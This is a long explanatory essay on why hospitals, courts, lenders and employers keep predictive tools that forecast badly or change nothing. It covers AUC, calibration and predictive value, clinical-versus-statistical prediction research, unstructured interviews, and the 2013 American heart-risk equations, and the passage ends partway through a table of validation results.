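# Why institutions keep predictive tools that do not work, and how those tools are retired

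## What a predictive tool is and how its failure can be measured

A predictive tool is a formula, checklist, score or trained model that estimates how likely an outcome is for a particular person or case. Hospitals use these tools to decide whom to treat, courts to decide whom to release, and lenders to decide which loans to approve. Some of the tools forecast badly, and others forecast fairly well but make no difference. Institutions have often kept using both kinds for years after evidence showed these failures.

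An early case comes from the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War, where Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate in economics, served as a weather officer. Some of his colleagues had to forecast the weather a month ahead, and the unit's statisticians tested the forecasting methods. According to the biographical note *Kenneth J. Arrow* (1986), they compared the forecasts with the historical average for the date in question. Arrow described the rest in an essay for the collection *Eminent Economists*, in a passage quoted by Syll (2014) in *Why economic forecasting is such a worthless waste of time*. The forecasts "differed in no way from chance", and the forecasters accepted this and asked their superiors to discontinue the work. The reply was that the commanding general was "well aware that the forecasts are no good" but needed them "for planning purposes".

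Arrow gave the wording of the reply as approximate, so the anecdote is better evidence for the test than for the general's reasons. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (Saltelli, 2017) tells it as an example of the ritual use of models, and connects it with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea that officials can use scientific knowledge to make a decision look as if it rests on a publicly checkable process rather than on somebody's whim.

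The weather officers' forecasts were also easier to check than a hospital or court score. At the end of the month everybody knew what the weather had been, whatever the forecast, and nothing the general did with the forecast could change the weather.

### What counts as a predictive tool

Before surgery, the ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use the estimate to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. Judges and parole boards consult risk assessment instruments, which *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes as checklists that summarise risk factors to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that in banking, the estimated risk of default determines whether an applicant gets a loan.

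Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, count anything from a regression on a few numbers to a large language model as a predictive tool, so long as an institution uses its output to make decisions about people. They also point out that a few officials make decisions about many people, who can only respond to, appeal or contest them.

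Most tools produce a score, which institutions must turn into an action. They either sort the scores into risk categories (low, medium, high) or set a threshold above which staff act. Much of what goes wrong with a tool happens at this step, when an institution applies a badly chosen cut-off to a defensible score.

### AUC, calibration, base rate and PPV

Statisticians judge predictive tools by several measures, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another. The most widely quoted is the AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. A tool with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than chance, and one with an AUC of 1 ranks people perfectly.

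*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as an example. ADNEX's developers built the model with data from 5,909 people recruited between 1999 and 2012. Researchers then tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. Testing a model on people, places or periods other than those used to build it is called external validation. The AUC was 0.91, which means that if one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour are picked at random, the model gives the higher risk to the woman with the malignant tumour about 91 times in 100.

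The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave it at 0.91. But no woman would then reach the 10% threshold that experts often recommend for the advanced operation, because the highest possible risk would be 1%.

Checking calibration reveals this error. A tool is well calibrated if its predicted chances match what happens, so that about 20 of 100 people given a 20% risk have the outcome. After the division by 100, the predicted risks of the 894 women would add up to fewer than nine expected cancers, compared with 434 actual ones. But good calibration is not enough either. A tool that gave every patient the group's average risk would be right on average but would not separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, so its AUC would be 0.5. The historical average for the date is a forecast of this kind, and the Army's month-ahead forecasts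 did no better.

The base rate, meaning how common the outcome is in the group, governs how much a flag is worth. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 people for a condition that 1% of them have. Ten people have it and 990 do not. The tool flags 80% of the true cases, which makes 8, and wrongly flags 10% of the others, which makes 99. So 107 people get a flag and 8 of them have the condition. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that turn out to have the outcome, is 8/107, or about 7.5%. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of true cases flagged and *f* the share of other people flagged wrongly, then

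PPV = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If a specialist clinic uses the same tool on 1,000 people, 20% of whom have the condition, the tool flags 160 of the 200 people who have it and 80 of the 800 who don't, so the PPV is 160/240, or 67%. Treated as a yes-or-no flag, with ties counted as half, the tool has an AUC of 0.85 in both places.

Simple accuracy misleads in a different way. In the 1% group, the tool classifies 899 of 1,000 people correctly, but a rule of flagging nobody would classify 990 correctly.

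Whether a PPV of 7.5% is good enough depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. Surgeons who adopt the 10% threshold for ADNEX accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. By that standard, 8 true flags would justify up to 72 false ones. The screening tool raises 99 false flags, so if every flag led to such an operation, the hospital would do better to operate on nobody. If a flag led only to a cheap blood test, 99 false flags might be acceptable. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUC value makes a model "useful", and that good discrimination (the ability to rank people, which the AUC measures) and good calibration do not by themselves justify using it.

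### Four ways of being ineffective

Tools fail for different reasons, and a repair for one does nothing for another.

Some tools were never valid for the population they are used on. Liu and colleagues explain that many jurisdictions lack the data or staff to build their own, so they take a public tool or buy one from a vendor. These tools were usually designed for other people and conditions, which makes the vendor's accuracy figures a poor guide to local results. The move from the 20% clinic to the 1% population above is a mild example because the tool kept its ability to rank people, which tools often lose. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, performance that looks excellent in the development data is often much lower in a separate dataset, even one from the same population, and calibration is more likely to suffer than ranking. The same guide criticizes the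 loose use of the word "validated", which people can mistake for approval.

Other tools worked once but have since lost accuracy because the population, the data or the practice changed. This loss is called drift. Van Calster and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no test can validate a model permanently, because patients and measurement procedures vary from place to place and change with time. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* agrees and adds that even a precise description of the intended setting does not help for long if the setting changes. Revalidation, which repeats the test after the tool has gone into use, is the direct way to find drift. It has to be funded, and until it is done the tool keeps producing plausible numbers.

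A sound formula can also be implemented wrongly. A programmer types in a wrong weight, or a clinic enters heights in inches where the formula needs centimetres. Staff can also make the subtler error of measuring the inputs differently than researchers did in validation. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* reports that such differences changed performance substantially. These mistakes usually cause silent failure, meaning wrong output with no error message, complaint or visible breakdown. Reoffending scores in Dutch probation and US federal prisons contained errors but looked like any other scores.

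The remaining possibility is that a tool forecasts fairly well but has no effect on decisions or outcomes. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System scores pupils on their risk of leaving school, and Liu and colleagues cite an observational study that suggested it had weak or null effects on student success. They also cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial is stronger evidence, but it tested a larger intervention, because students received advice and not only a score.

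Sometimes a tool fails because staff do not use it. In a large pilot in employment services, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so a better formula would not have helped. The relevant comparison is with what the institution would do without the tool, which might be to rely on a judge's discretion or a crude priority list. A tool of middling accuracy may or may not improve on that.

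### Why users seldom see the failure

One reason is delay. Tests of reoffending scores commonly ask whether a person commits a new crime within two years, and by then the official who read the score has handled hundreds of other people and may have changed jobs. Failure is even harder to notice when the outcome is rare. In the 1% example, the tool leaves 893 people without a flag, and only 2 of them have the condition. A nurse who reassures these people will be right 99.8% of the time and will have good reason to think the tool works, although she would be right 99% of the time if she reassured everybody without it.

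Another reason is that institutions see outcomes only for the cases they decided one way. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). They use the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to automate small loans and had records from human loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but there were none for loans that the officer had refused and the model would have approved. If a model would lend to ten people whom the officers turned away, the data are consistent with any number of defaults from zero to ten.

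The blind spot is convenient for the lender because, as D'Amour notes, the visible errors, loans that go bad, mostly hurt the lender, while the invisible ones, refusals of people who would have repaid, mostly hurt the applicants. Analysts cannot simply fill in the missing outcomes from similar cases. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that the original deciders may have acted on information nobody recorded, and that ignoring this leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. Analysts can partly address the problem by using differences between deciders, since more lenient judges and loan officers leave fewer outcomes hidden.

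A useful tool can score badly because people act on its forecasts. Suppose a tool marks 100 patients on a hospital ward as high risk and 100 as low risk. Without any action, 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would deteriorate, giving an AUC of 0.70. The nurses then watch the high-risk patients closely, and only 10 of them deteriorate. The warning has spared 30 people, but the two groups now have the same outcomes, so the AUC falls to 0.50, the same as random guessing. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) calls such a tool "beneficial self-defeating" and suggests that the effect could bear on the poor test results of a sepsis alert in American hospitals. A manager who looked only at the AUC might withdraw a tool that was helping patients.

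Their main example is the opposite case. A medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer, because the treatment has side effects. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and the centre restricts the therapy to patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit from it.

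Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of 100 patients with slow tumours and 40 of 100 with fast tumours survived six months under the old policy, giving an AUC of 0.60. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of the patients with fast tumours survive, and the AUC rises to 0.71. The model now looks better than it did when the centre adopted it, although 20 more people have died. Calibration would reveal a gap, because the model predicts 40% survival for fast tumours and only 20% of those patients survive. But a monitoring team could easily misread the gap and lower the formula's survival estimate for fast tumours, which would entrench the mistake of withholding radiotherapy.

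van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases exist in a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient feature, an old policy that treated everyone alike and an unchanged mix of patients. In simulations they found them under ordinary treatment effects as well, sometimes with a rise in AUC of more than 0.1. They also prove something awkward for the usual idea of a well-behaved tool. If a model is calibrated both before its introduction and after it, then either nobody's treatment changed or the treatment changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. Real hospitals are messier than the model, so the theorem is a warning about how to read the statistics and not a verdict on any particular tool.

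Self-fulfilling forecasts can also hide drift. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a form of life support that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. People who have had stem-cell transplants fall below that threshold. ECMO then improves enough that some of them could survive on it, but none receives it, so no new data contradict the old estimate. Even a correct prediction can prevent learning in this way. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes forecasts that change the outcome from forecasts that change only how it comes about. If a forecast of death leads doctors to withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the forecast was true, but nobody can tell that from the death.

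Comparing outcomes before and after a tool's introduction gives only weak evidence of its effect, because other things change in the same period. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which caregivers have access to the tool and compare how each group's patients fare, regardless of how accurate the forecasts are. Such a trial requires the institution to withhold the tool from some of its staff and to admit beforehand that it does not know whether the tool works.

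## Expert judgement against statistical formulas

When an institution withholds or withdraws a predictive tool, a professional usually makes the forecast instead, by reading the file, perhaps talking to the person, and combining the facts in their head. Psychologists call this expert (or clinical) judgement. In actuarial (or statistical) prediction, a fixed rule combines the facts, and the result is the same whoever applies it. Expert judgement is much the older method, and since the 1920s researchers have tested it against rules in well over a hundred studies. It seldom did better than the rules and often did worse, yet most professionals kept using it.

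### Meehl's comparison of 1954

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the earliest test they knew of, a study of 3,000 Illinois parolees by the sociologist Ernest Burgess that the state's parole board published in 1928. Burgess listed 21 facts, such as type of crime and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but markedly worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable share of cases undecided.

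By 1954, about 20 studies had compared professionals' predictions with those of a statistical formula, and the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed them in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the professionals in every study. Meehl had credited the professionals with one win, but a critic showed that the study's statistics were inflated and that the result was a tie. The professionals often had more information. In a 1943 study of college grades, the formula used only an aptitude test score and the student's school record. The counsellors had those as well as interest and personality tests, an eight-page form and an interview. Their predictions were as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

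Meehl distinguished the kind of information a forecaster has from the way the forecaster combines it. A formula can use soft information, including a professional's own impressions. In 1941 Wittman forecast how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy by adding up 30 ratings, which she weighted by judgement. Some ratings were highly interpretive, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Her scale still put about 81% of the 343 patients in the correct one of five outcome grades, compared with about 45% for the psychiatrists.

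### What the later reviews found

Meehl's book prompted many new comparisons. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, combined 136 of them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. The forecasts concerned diagnoses, parole violations, business failures and football results. Grove and Meehl write that the team included a study only if the professionals and the rule forecast the same cases, and that the professionals in every study had at least as much information as the rule. The team counted a difference only if it was at least about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct forecasts.

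By that standard, the rule was more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and the professionals were more accurate in 8. On average, the rules were about 10% more accurate. The 8 exceptions had no field or profession in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and the professionals' extra information. The professionals' training and experience made little difference.

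Almost half of these results are ties, so the review is stronger evidence that rules are rarely worse than experts, and weaker evidence that they are much better. Grove and Meehl count the ties in favor of the rule because it usually costs less. Meehl calculated that a case conference at the Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But they concede that a commercial computer report on a personality test cost about $30, while a clinician earning $30 an hour could read the same results in 10 to 40 minutes, for $5 to $20.

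Statistical methods were also somewhat more accurate than mental health practitioners across 67 studies from 56 years of research. In the most stringent group of studies, their advantage was 13%.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and admissions. It measured accuracy by the correlation between forecast and outcome, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together.

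| Outcome | Fixed rule | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic achievement | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The gap between formula and expert judgement is widest, in absolute terms, for job performance, although many of the experts knew the jobs and organisations well. Even there, the formula accounts for only about 19% of the variation in performance, and judgement for about 8% (the squared correlations). Kuncel and colleagues also corrected for the fact that a formula looks best on the data used to fit it. Under their strictest correction, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. In one sample of 38 students, faculty ratings beat the formula, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.54. The findings have had little effect on practice, and Meijer,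 Neumann and colleagues (2020) report that practitioners and policy makers seldom combine information by rule.

### Why a fixed rule tends to win

Much of the rule's advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality test results whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician he fitted an equation to imitate the clinician's judgements, without using the correct diagnoses. Each equation predicted the real diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated. It used the clinician's imperfect weights but, unlike the clinician, applied them in the same way to every patient. Other researchers have repeated the result in 15 studies, although the improvement is small.

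When clinicians depart from their usual way of weighing evidence, they could in principle be acting on insight. A recruiter might sense, for example, that one applicant's work history deserves extra weight. Kuncel and colleagues cite research that found judges usually added little or no accuracy beyond a simple weighted formula. Practice helps less than one might expect. In an earlier experiment, Goldberg gave judges immediate feedback on 861 judgements, and they still did worse than an equation that gave four variables equal weight.

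Vivid but irrelevant details also make expert judgement worse. In experiments on the dilution effect, people who receive useless information along with useful information rely less on the useful part. A statistical formula is unaffected by any detail its designer left out.

A formula ignores facts it was not designed to consider, and Meehl recognised that this can be a weakness. Suppose an equation gives Professor X a probability of 0.84 of going to the cinema on Friday night, but a researcher then learns that he broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to trust the equation. Psychologists call such facts "broken legs", and professionals often cite the example to defend overriding a formula, as judges do when they depart from a bail score.

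Grove and Meehl use arithmetic to assess how often experts are right when they depart from a statistical rule. Suppose a parole board and a rule each make a yes-or-no forecast for 100 prisoners and agree on 80. Any difference in accuracy must come from the other 20, where exactly one of the two is right each time. If the board were right in more than 10 of those cases, it would be more accurate than the rule overall. Boards and clinicians almost never are, so their departures from the rule must usually be wrong at least as often as they are right.

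The argument applies to disagreements between experts and formulas taken as a whole. Grove and Meehl admit that some overrides could be sound, and that a larger number of disagreements caused only by inconsistent weighting could hide them. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two kinds. If sound overrides exist, they would advise a high threshold for overriding. A parole board's hunch about a prisoner's attitude is harder to verify than a hip cast, and its bearing on what the person will do is less clear.

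### The professionals' objections

Grove and Meehl reply to 17 objections to using formulas. The most serious for an institution is that a formula built elsewhere may not suit the local population. They answer that if a formula beat professionals by 20% in several studies, a local loss of 10% would still leave it ahead. They add that equal or even scrambled weights often predict nearly as well as the best ones, and that professionals also bring unvalidated habits from wherever they trained.

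This argument is persuasive for a formula that has repeatedly beaten professionals by a wide margin. It is less persuasive where the formula only matched them or where the only evidence comes from a vendor, and it does not address the loss of calibration that often follows a move to a new setting. Their practical advice to have a trainee or supervised clerk tally hits and misses until a few hundred cases have accumulated holds in any case. They respond in much the same way to the objection that formulas go out of date as the world changes. They recommend checking a formula again after several years, but they knew of no general evidence on how fast formulas lose accuracy.

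Other professionals object that statistics describe groups and that each patient is unique. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette with one of two revolvers, one holding a single live round and the other five. The odds matter even though the prisoner will play only once. Grove and Meehl accept that choosing the right group is a real difficulty. When Meehl was 75, an actuary's estimate of his chance of dying within a year went up if it included his damaged heart valve and down if it included his daily five-mile walk, though each estimate was correct for its own group.

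Some clinicians say that they want to change what happens to a patient, not predict it. Grove and Meehl reply that choosing a treatment always implies a forecast of its effect. That is true, but a model can forecast what will happen to a patient without forecasting what a treatment will do for them. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example, the model ranked patients' survival correctly, but doctors who followed it treated the wrong patients. The reviews compare accuracy, so they cannot show whether patients or applicants fared better when an institution followed the rule.

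Grove and Meehl mainly blame poor scientific education for professionals' resistance to formulas. They also mention fear of losing jobs. If a formula let two social workers write the pre-sentence reports that 20 now write for judges, the other 18 might not welcome it. Grove and Meehl offer no measurements to support these explanations, and Meehl had been involved in the dispute for four decades.

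### The Israeli army's officer tests

*Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence* (Kahneman, 2011) describes how Daniel Kahneman, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, helped to choose candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. In one test, eight soldiers without insignia had to get themselves and a long log over a six-foot wall without letting the log touch the wall or the ground. Kahneman and a colleague noted who took charge, who gave up and who lost his temper. After several such tests they graded each man's leadership and decided who was eligible, and they rarely felt any doubt.

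Every few months the assessors learned how their candidates had done at the officer school. Their forecasts, Kahneman writes, were "better than blind guesses, but not by much". The news depressed them for a while, but the next batch of candidates arrived the following day, and they had orders and a routine to follow. They went on testing and grading in the same way, almost as confident about each new soldier as before. Kahneman named this the "illusion of validity" and compared it to a visual illusion, which still looks real to someone who knows it is false.

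He wrote this account decades later and gives no figures for the officer tests. Still, it shows that good feedback is not enough to make an institution drop a method. The assessors received regular reports of their own results, which most users of predictive tools lack. But they had no authority to stop the tests, and the reports did not weaken the impression a soldier made at the wall.

The army did change another procedure, in which interviewers chatted with each new recruit for fifteen minutes and then predicted which branch would suit him. RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* (2011) reports that the correlation between these predictions and the recruits' later performance was zero, and that in 1955 the army gave Kahneman, then 21, the job of designing a new system. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Daniel Kahneman*, an article on hiring, he chose the criteria, wrote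 factual questions, made the interviewers keep to them and had them score each recruit on each criterion. Over the following decades the army found that the scores led to better assignments.

Kahneman later found the same confidence in a firm that managed money for wealthy clients. He compared the results of about 25 advisers between every pair of years in an eight-year period and found an average correlation of 0.01. An adviser who did well in one year was no more likely than the others to do well in another, so the firm's bonuses rewarded luck. When he told the directors this at dinner, they did not dispute it and calmly went on with the meal. Kahneman believes that nothing changed afterwards, though he did not follow up.

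He trusts expert intuition where the environment is regular enough to be predictable and experts learn quickly about their mistakes, as anaesthetists do. Forecasts of reoffending or of how a career will go do not meet the second condition, because the feedback is slow and incomplete.

### The unstructured job interview

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind, so different applicants get different questions. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2012) tested whether such interviews make forecasts worse or just fail to improve them. In the study, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's average grade for one semester. The experimenters gave the interviewers the student's previous average and told them it was the best statistical predictor available.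 Most interviewers also predicted the average of a student they had not met.

The predictions correlated 0.31 with the actual grades when made after an interview and 0.61 when made without one. The previous grade average alone would have given a correlation of 0.65, so the interviewers would have done better to use it as their prediction.

In a second part of the experiment, interviewees in one group stopped answering truthfully halfway through, without the interviewers' knowledge. They answered yes if the last two words of a question began with letters from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. No interview broke down. These interviewers' predictions were no less accurate than those of the other interviewers, and they rated the interview as at least as informative.

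In a follow-up, 64 students watched recorded interviews. After the experimenters told them that half the recordings contained random answers, 19 of the 32 who had seen a random one still judged it genuine. The interviews did not reduce accuracy in this study, with correlations of 0.28 with an interview and 0.26 without. In a third study, participants said they would rather have a random interview than none at all. The finding that interviews reduce accuracy is less secure than the finding that participants drew confidence from meaningless answers, which appeared in both the original study and the follow-up. The evidence of reduced accuracy also comes from students, not trained recruiters, predicting a handful of grade averages.

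Real employment interviews do predict job performance to some extent. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) cite a 1994 meta-analysis that found correlations of 0.33 for unstructured interviews and 0.44 for structured ones, in which every applicant gets the same questions. But employers see only the performance of people they hired, so researchers scale such figures up to estimate what they would be among all applicants. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that earlier researchers had often scaled them up too far. Their revised figure for unstructured interviews was 0.19. Structured interviews, at 0.42, predicted performance better than any other method, and the figure for tests of cognitive ability, which hiring formulas often use, fell from 0.51 to 0.31.

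Recruiters have largely ignored these rankings. Dana and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Scott Highhouse (2008) suggesting that human resources executives believe most in unstructured interviews, even when they know the evidence favours structured assessment. Grove and Meehl's main explanation, ignorance of the research, does not account for these executives' belief.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

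Experiments on how people react to formulas have had mixed results. In one, reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast outcomes such as the success of business students. They paid participants for accuracy and let them choose whether their payment depended on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

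Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, by contrast, found a preference for algorithms in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants estimated a quantity, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise the estimate. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people.

Logg's participants saw a label and a number and did not learn whether the advice was wrong, while Dietvorst's saw the errors. Logg and her colleagues also found that the preference for the algorithm's advice weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. In their study, professional forecasters used the advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. So the results conflict less than the titles suggest. People accept a formula's advice fairly readily until they see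 it fail or until it competes with their own expertise.

This helps to explain how expert judgement and weak formulas can both survive. An official who uses a score rarely sees its mistakes, so is closer to the position of Logg's participants than to that of Dietvorst's. Aversion therefore does not always lead institutions to drop a bad score soon after its first mistakes.

### What replaces a formula

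A weak formula may still be worth keeping, because the professionals who take over may forecast worse. The reviews make this a serious possibility, but they don't show whether it is true of a particular tool. Researchers had often fitted the formulas in those reviews to the task, and a tool that has a programming error or was built for another population may well do worse than the staff. The institution has to compare the tool with its staff on the same cases.

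An institution can also choose a method between the old formula and free judgement. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that where there are too few data to fit a new rule, experts can agree once on how much weight to give each factor, and the institution can then apply those weights to everybody. This keeps the experts' knowledge and removes their inconsistency in applying it.

To test its judgement, an institution must record each forecast before the outcome is known, which few do, and then find out what happened to the people it turned away. The Texas legislature accidentally created such a test in 1979, when it required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more applicants. The school had already rejected them, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. Dana and colleagues report that, by the end of medical training and one postgraduate year, these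 students did not differ meaningfully from those the school had chosen first in drop-out rates, academic or clinical performance, or honours. Without the legislature's order, the school would have had no record of how those 50 people performed and no reason to doubt its interviewers.

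## Heart disease risk equations

Researchers have tested heart disease risk formulas against real outcomes many times. They record people's age, blood pressure and cholesterol, wait about ten years, and count who has had a heart attack or a stroke. American guidelines nevertheless kept one set of equations for more than twelve years after two researchers showed that it overestimated risk.

### A surplus of untested models

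Doctors call their predictive tools clinical prediction models. In *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025) estimated that researchers published about 148,000 articles presenting new models between 1995 and 2020, based on a random sample of 10,660 articles from 5.7 million search results. Extending the trend to the years 1950 to 2024 gave nearly 250,000, though this figure is less certain. Only about 36,000 articles from 1995 to 2020 reported an external validation.

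Arshi, Cowley and colleagues' *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models* (2025), a second study by the same group, followed up 109 of the model articles. By early 2022, researchers had externally validated the models from 18 articles and had also studied, for one article, whether using the model improved care. The team then asked developers whether their models were in use. Developers of 34 models replied, and 17 of them reported use in clinics, typically at about five sites. Only 4 of those 17 models had later been externally validated, and none had a study of its effect on patients. Developers whose models were in use were probably more likely to reply, so the true rate of use is likely lower than half. But the replies show that some clinics adopt models without waiting for external validation or evidence of their effect on patients.

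Many models are untested because nobody else can compute them. Two-thirds of the 109 articles left out the final formula, and models published with a formula were about four times as likely to be validated later.

Heart disease also has a surplus of prediction models. Damen, Hooft and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction models for cardiovascular disease risk in the general population*, found 363 models in the literature up to June 2013. Researchers had externally validated 132 of them (36%), and independent teams had done so for only 70 (19%). For 92 models, the articles gave too little information to calculate a person's risk. A few models, mostly from the long-running study of residents of Framingham, Massachusetts, had dozens of validations each. Researchers soon tested the equations that American guidelines adopted in 2013 many times too, so a lack of evidence cannot explain how long those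 equations stayed in use.

### How the 2013 equations work

In November 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association released new cholesterol guidelines and an online risk calculator. The calculator used the Pooled Cohort Equations, which were developed from four American community studies with more than 24,000 participants aged 40 to 79, according to *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease*. A doctor enters the patient's age, sex, race, total and HDL ("good") cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, diabetes and smoking status, and whether the patient takes blood pressure drugs. The calculator then estimates the patient's chance of a first heart attack or stroke within ten years.

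The guideline recommended a statin, a drug that lowers LDL ("bad") cholesterol, for people without heart disease or diabetes whose estimated risk was 7.5% or more. For those with a risk between 5% and 7.5%, it advised doctor and patient to consider one.

Each equation turns the patient's details into a weighted sum, *L*, and converts the sum into a probability:

risk = 1 − *S*^exp(*L* − *M*)

Here *M* is the average of *L* in the group used to build the equation, and *S* is the chance that a person with average risk factors stays free of heart attack and stroke for ten years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 0.95. The equation then gives the average person a risk of 5%, and somebody whose *L* is 0.5 above average a risk of 8.1%. If people have become healthier since the researchers collected the data, so that *S* should now be 0.97, the second person's true risk is 4.9%. The equation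 still ranks everybody in the same order, so its AUC does not change. But a doctor who follows it would recommend a statin to a person whose true risk is below even the 5% line.

### The warning before publication

Within a week of the guideline's release, the cardiologist Paul Ridker and the epidemiologist Nancy Cook, both at Harvard Medical School, reported that the equations overestimated risk by 75% to 150% in three large studies of people who had been healthy at the start (Ridker and Cook, 2013, *Statins: new American guidelines for prevention of cardiovascular disease*). The equations had also overestimated risk in two groups that the guideline's developers had used for their own validation, as the developers acknowledged. Ridker and Cook calculated that 40% to 50% of the 33 million Americans above the 7.5% risk threshold might not belong there.

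They also objected to the principle of prescribing statins by predicted risk, since no statin trial had enrolled people on the basis of such a score. They gave the example of a 55-year-old smoker with high blood pressure and very low LDL cholesterol, whose predicted risk of 9.6% qualified him for a statin. A 60-year-old woman with high LDL cholesterol but no other risk factors had a predicted risk of 3.8% and was not recommended one. Smoking and blood pressure caused most of the man's risk, and the better treatment was to address those.

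The criticism was a year old by then. Gina Kolata's *Risk Calculator for Cholesterol Appears Flawed* (2013), in the *New York Times*, reported that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the federal agency that began the guidelines, had sent drafts to Ridker and Cook separately. Both replied that the calculator did not work on the populations its makers had tested. Soon afterwards the institute handed the guidelines over to the two heart associations. An institute official told Kolata that it had passed the reviews on, but CBS News' *Experts question risk calculator released with new cholesterol guidelines* (2013) reported that the committee may never have received them. It is unclear whether the reviews were lost in the handover or the committee received them and kept the equations anyway.

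Steven Nissen, a former president of the American College of Cardiology, called for a pause. The associations refused at a press conference, which the New England Journal of Medicine's blog covered in *Controversy Erupts Over Accuracy of Cardiovascular Risk Calculator for Guidelines* (2013). Donald Lloyd-Jones, who helped write the guideline, argued that Ridker and Cook had used unusually healthy volunteers and that the people at highest risk were already taking statins, which prevented some of the predicted events. He promised that "over time we will modify the risk scores".

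Both sides had outside interests. Ridker was a co-inventor on patents for a rival kind of risk marker, and critics counted industry ties among 8 of the 15 panel members, as Ioannidis (2014) noted in *More Than a Billion People Taking Statins?*.

### What later tests found

Lloyd-Jones's defence depended on testing the equations on the people they were meant for. REGARDS, a study of stroke that recruited 30,239 American adults aged 45 or over between 2003 and 2007, made this possible. Of these, 10,997 faced the decision the equations were meant to inform, because they had no heart disease or diabetes, their LDL cholesterol was neither very low nor very high, and they took no statin. Their results over five years were as follows.

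| Predicted ten-year risk | Predicted events per 1,000 people per year | Observed events per 1,000 people per year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 5% to 7.5% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 7.5% to 10% | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 10% or more | 15.1 | 12.0 |

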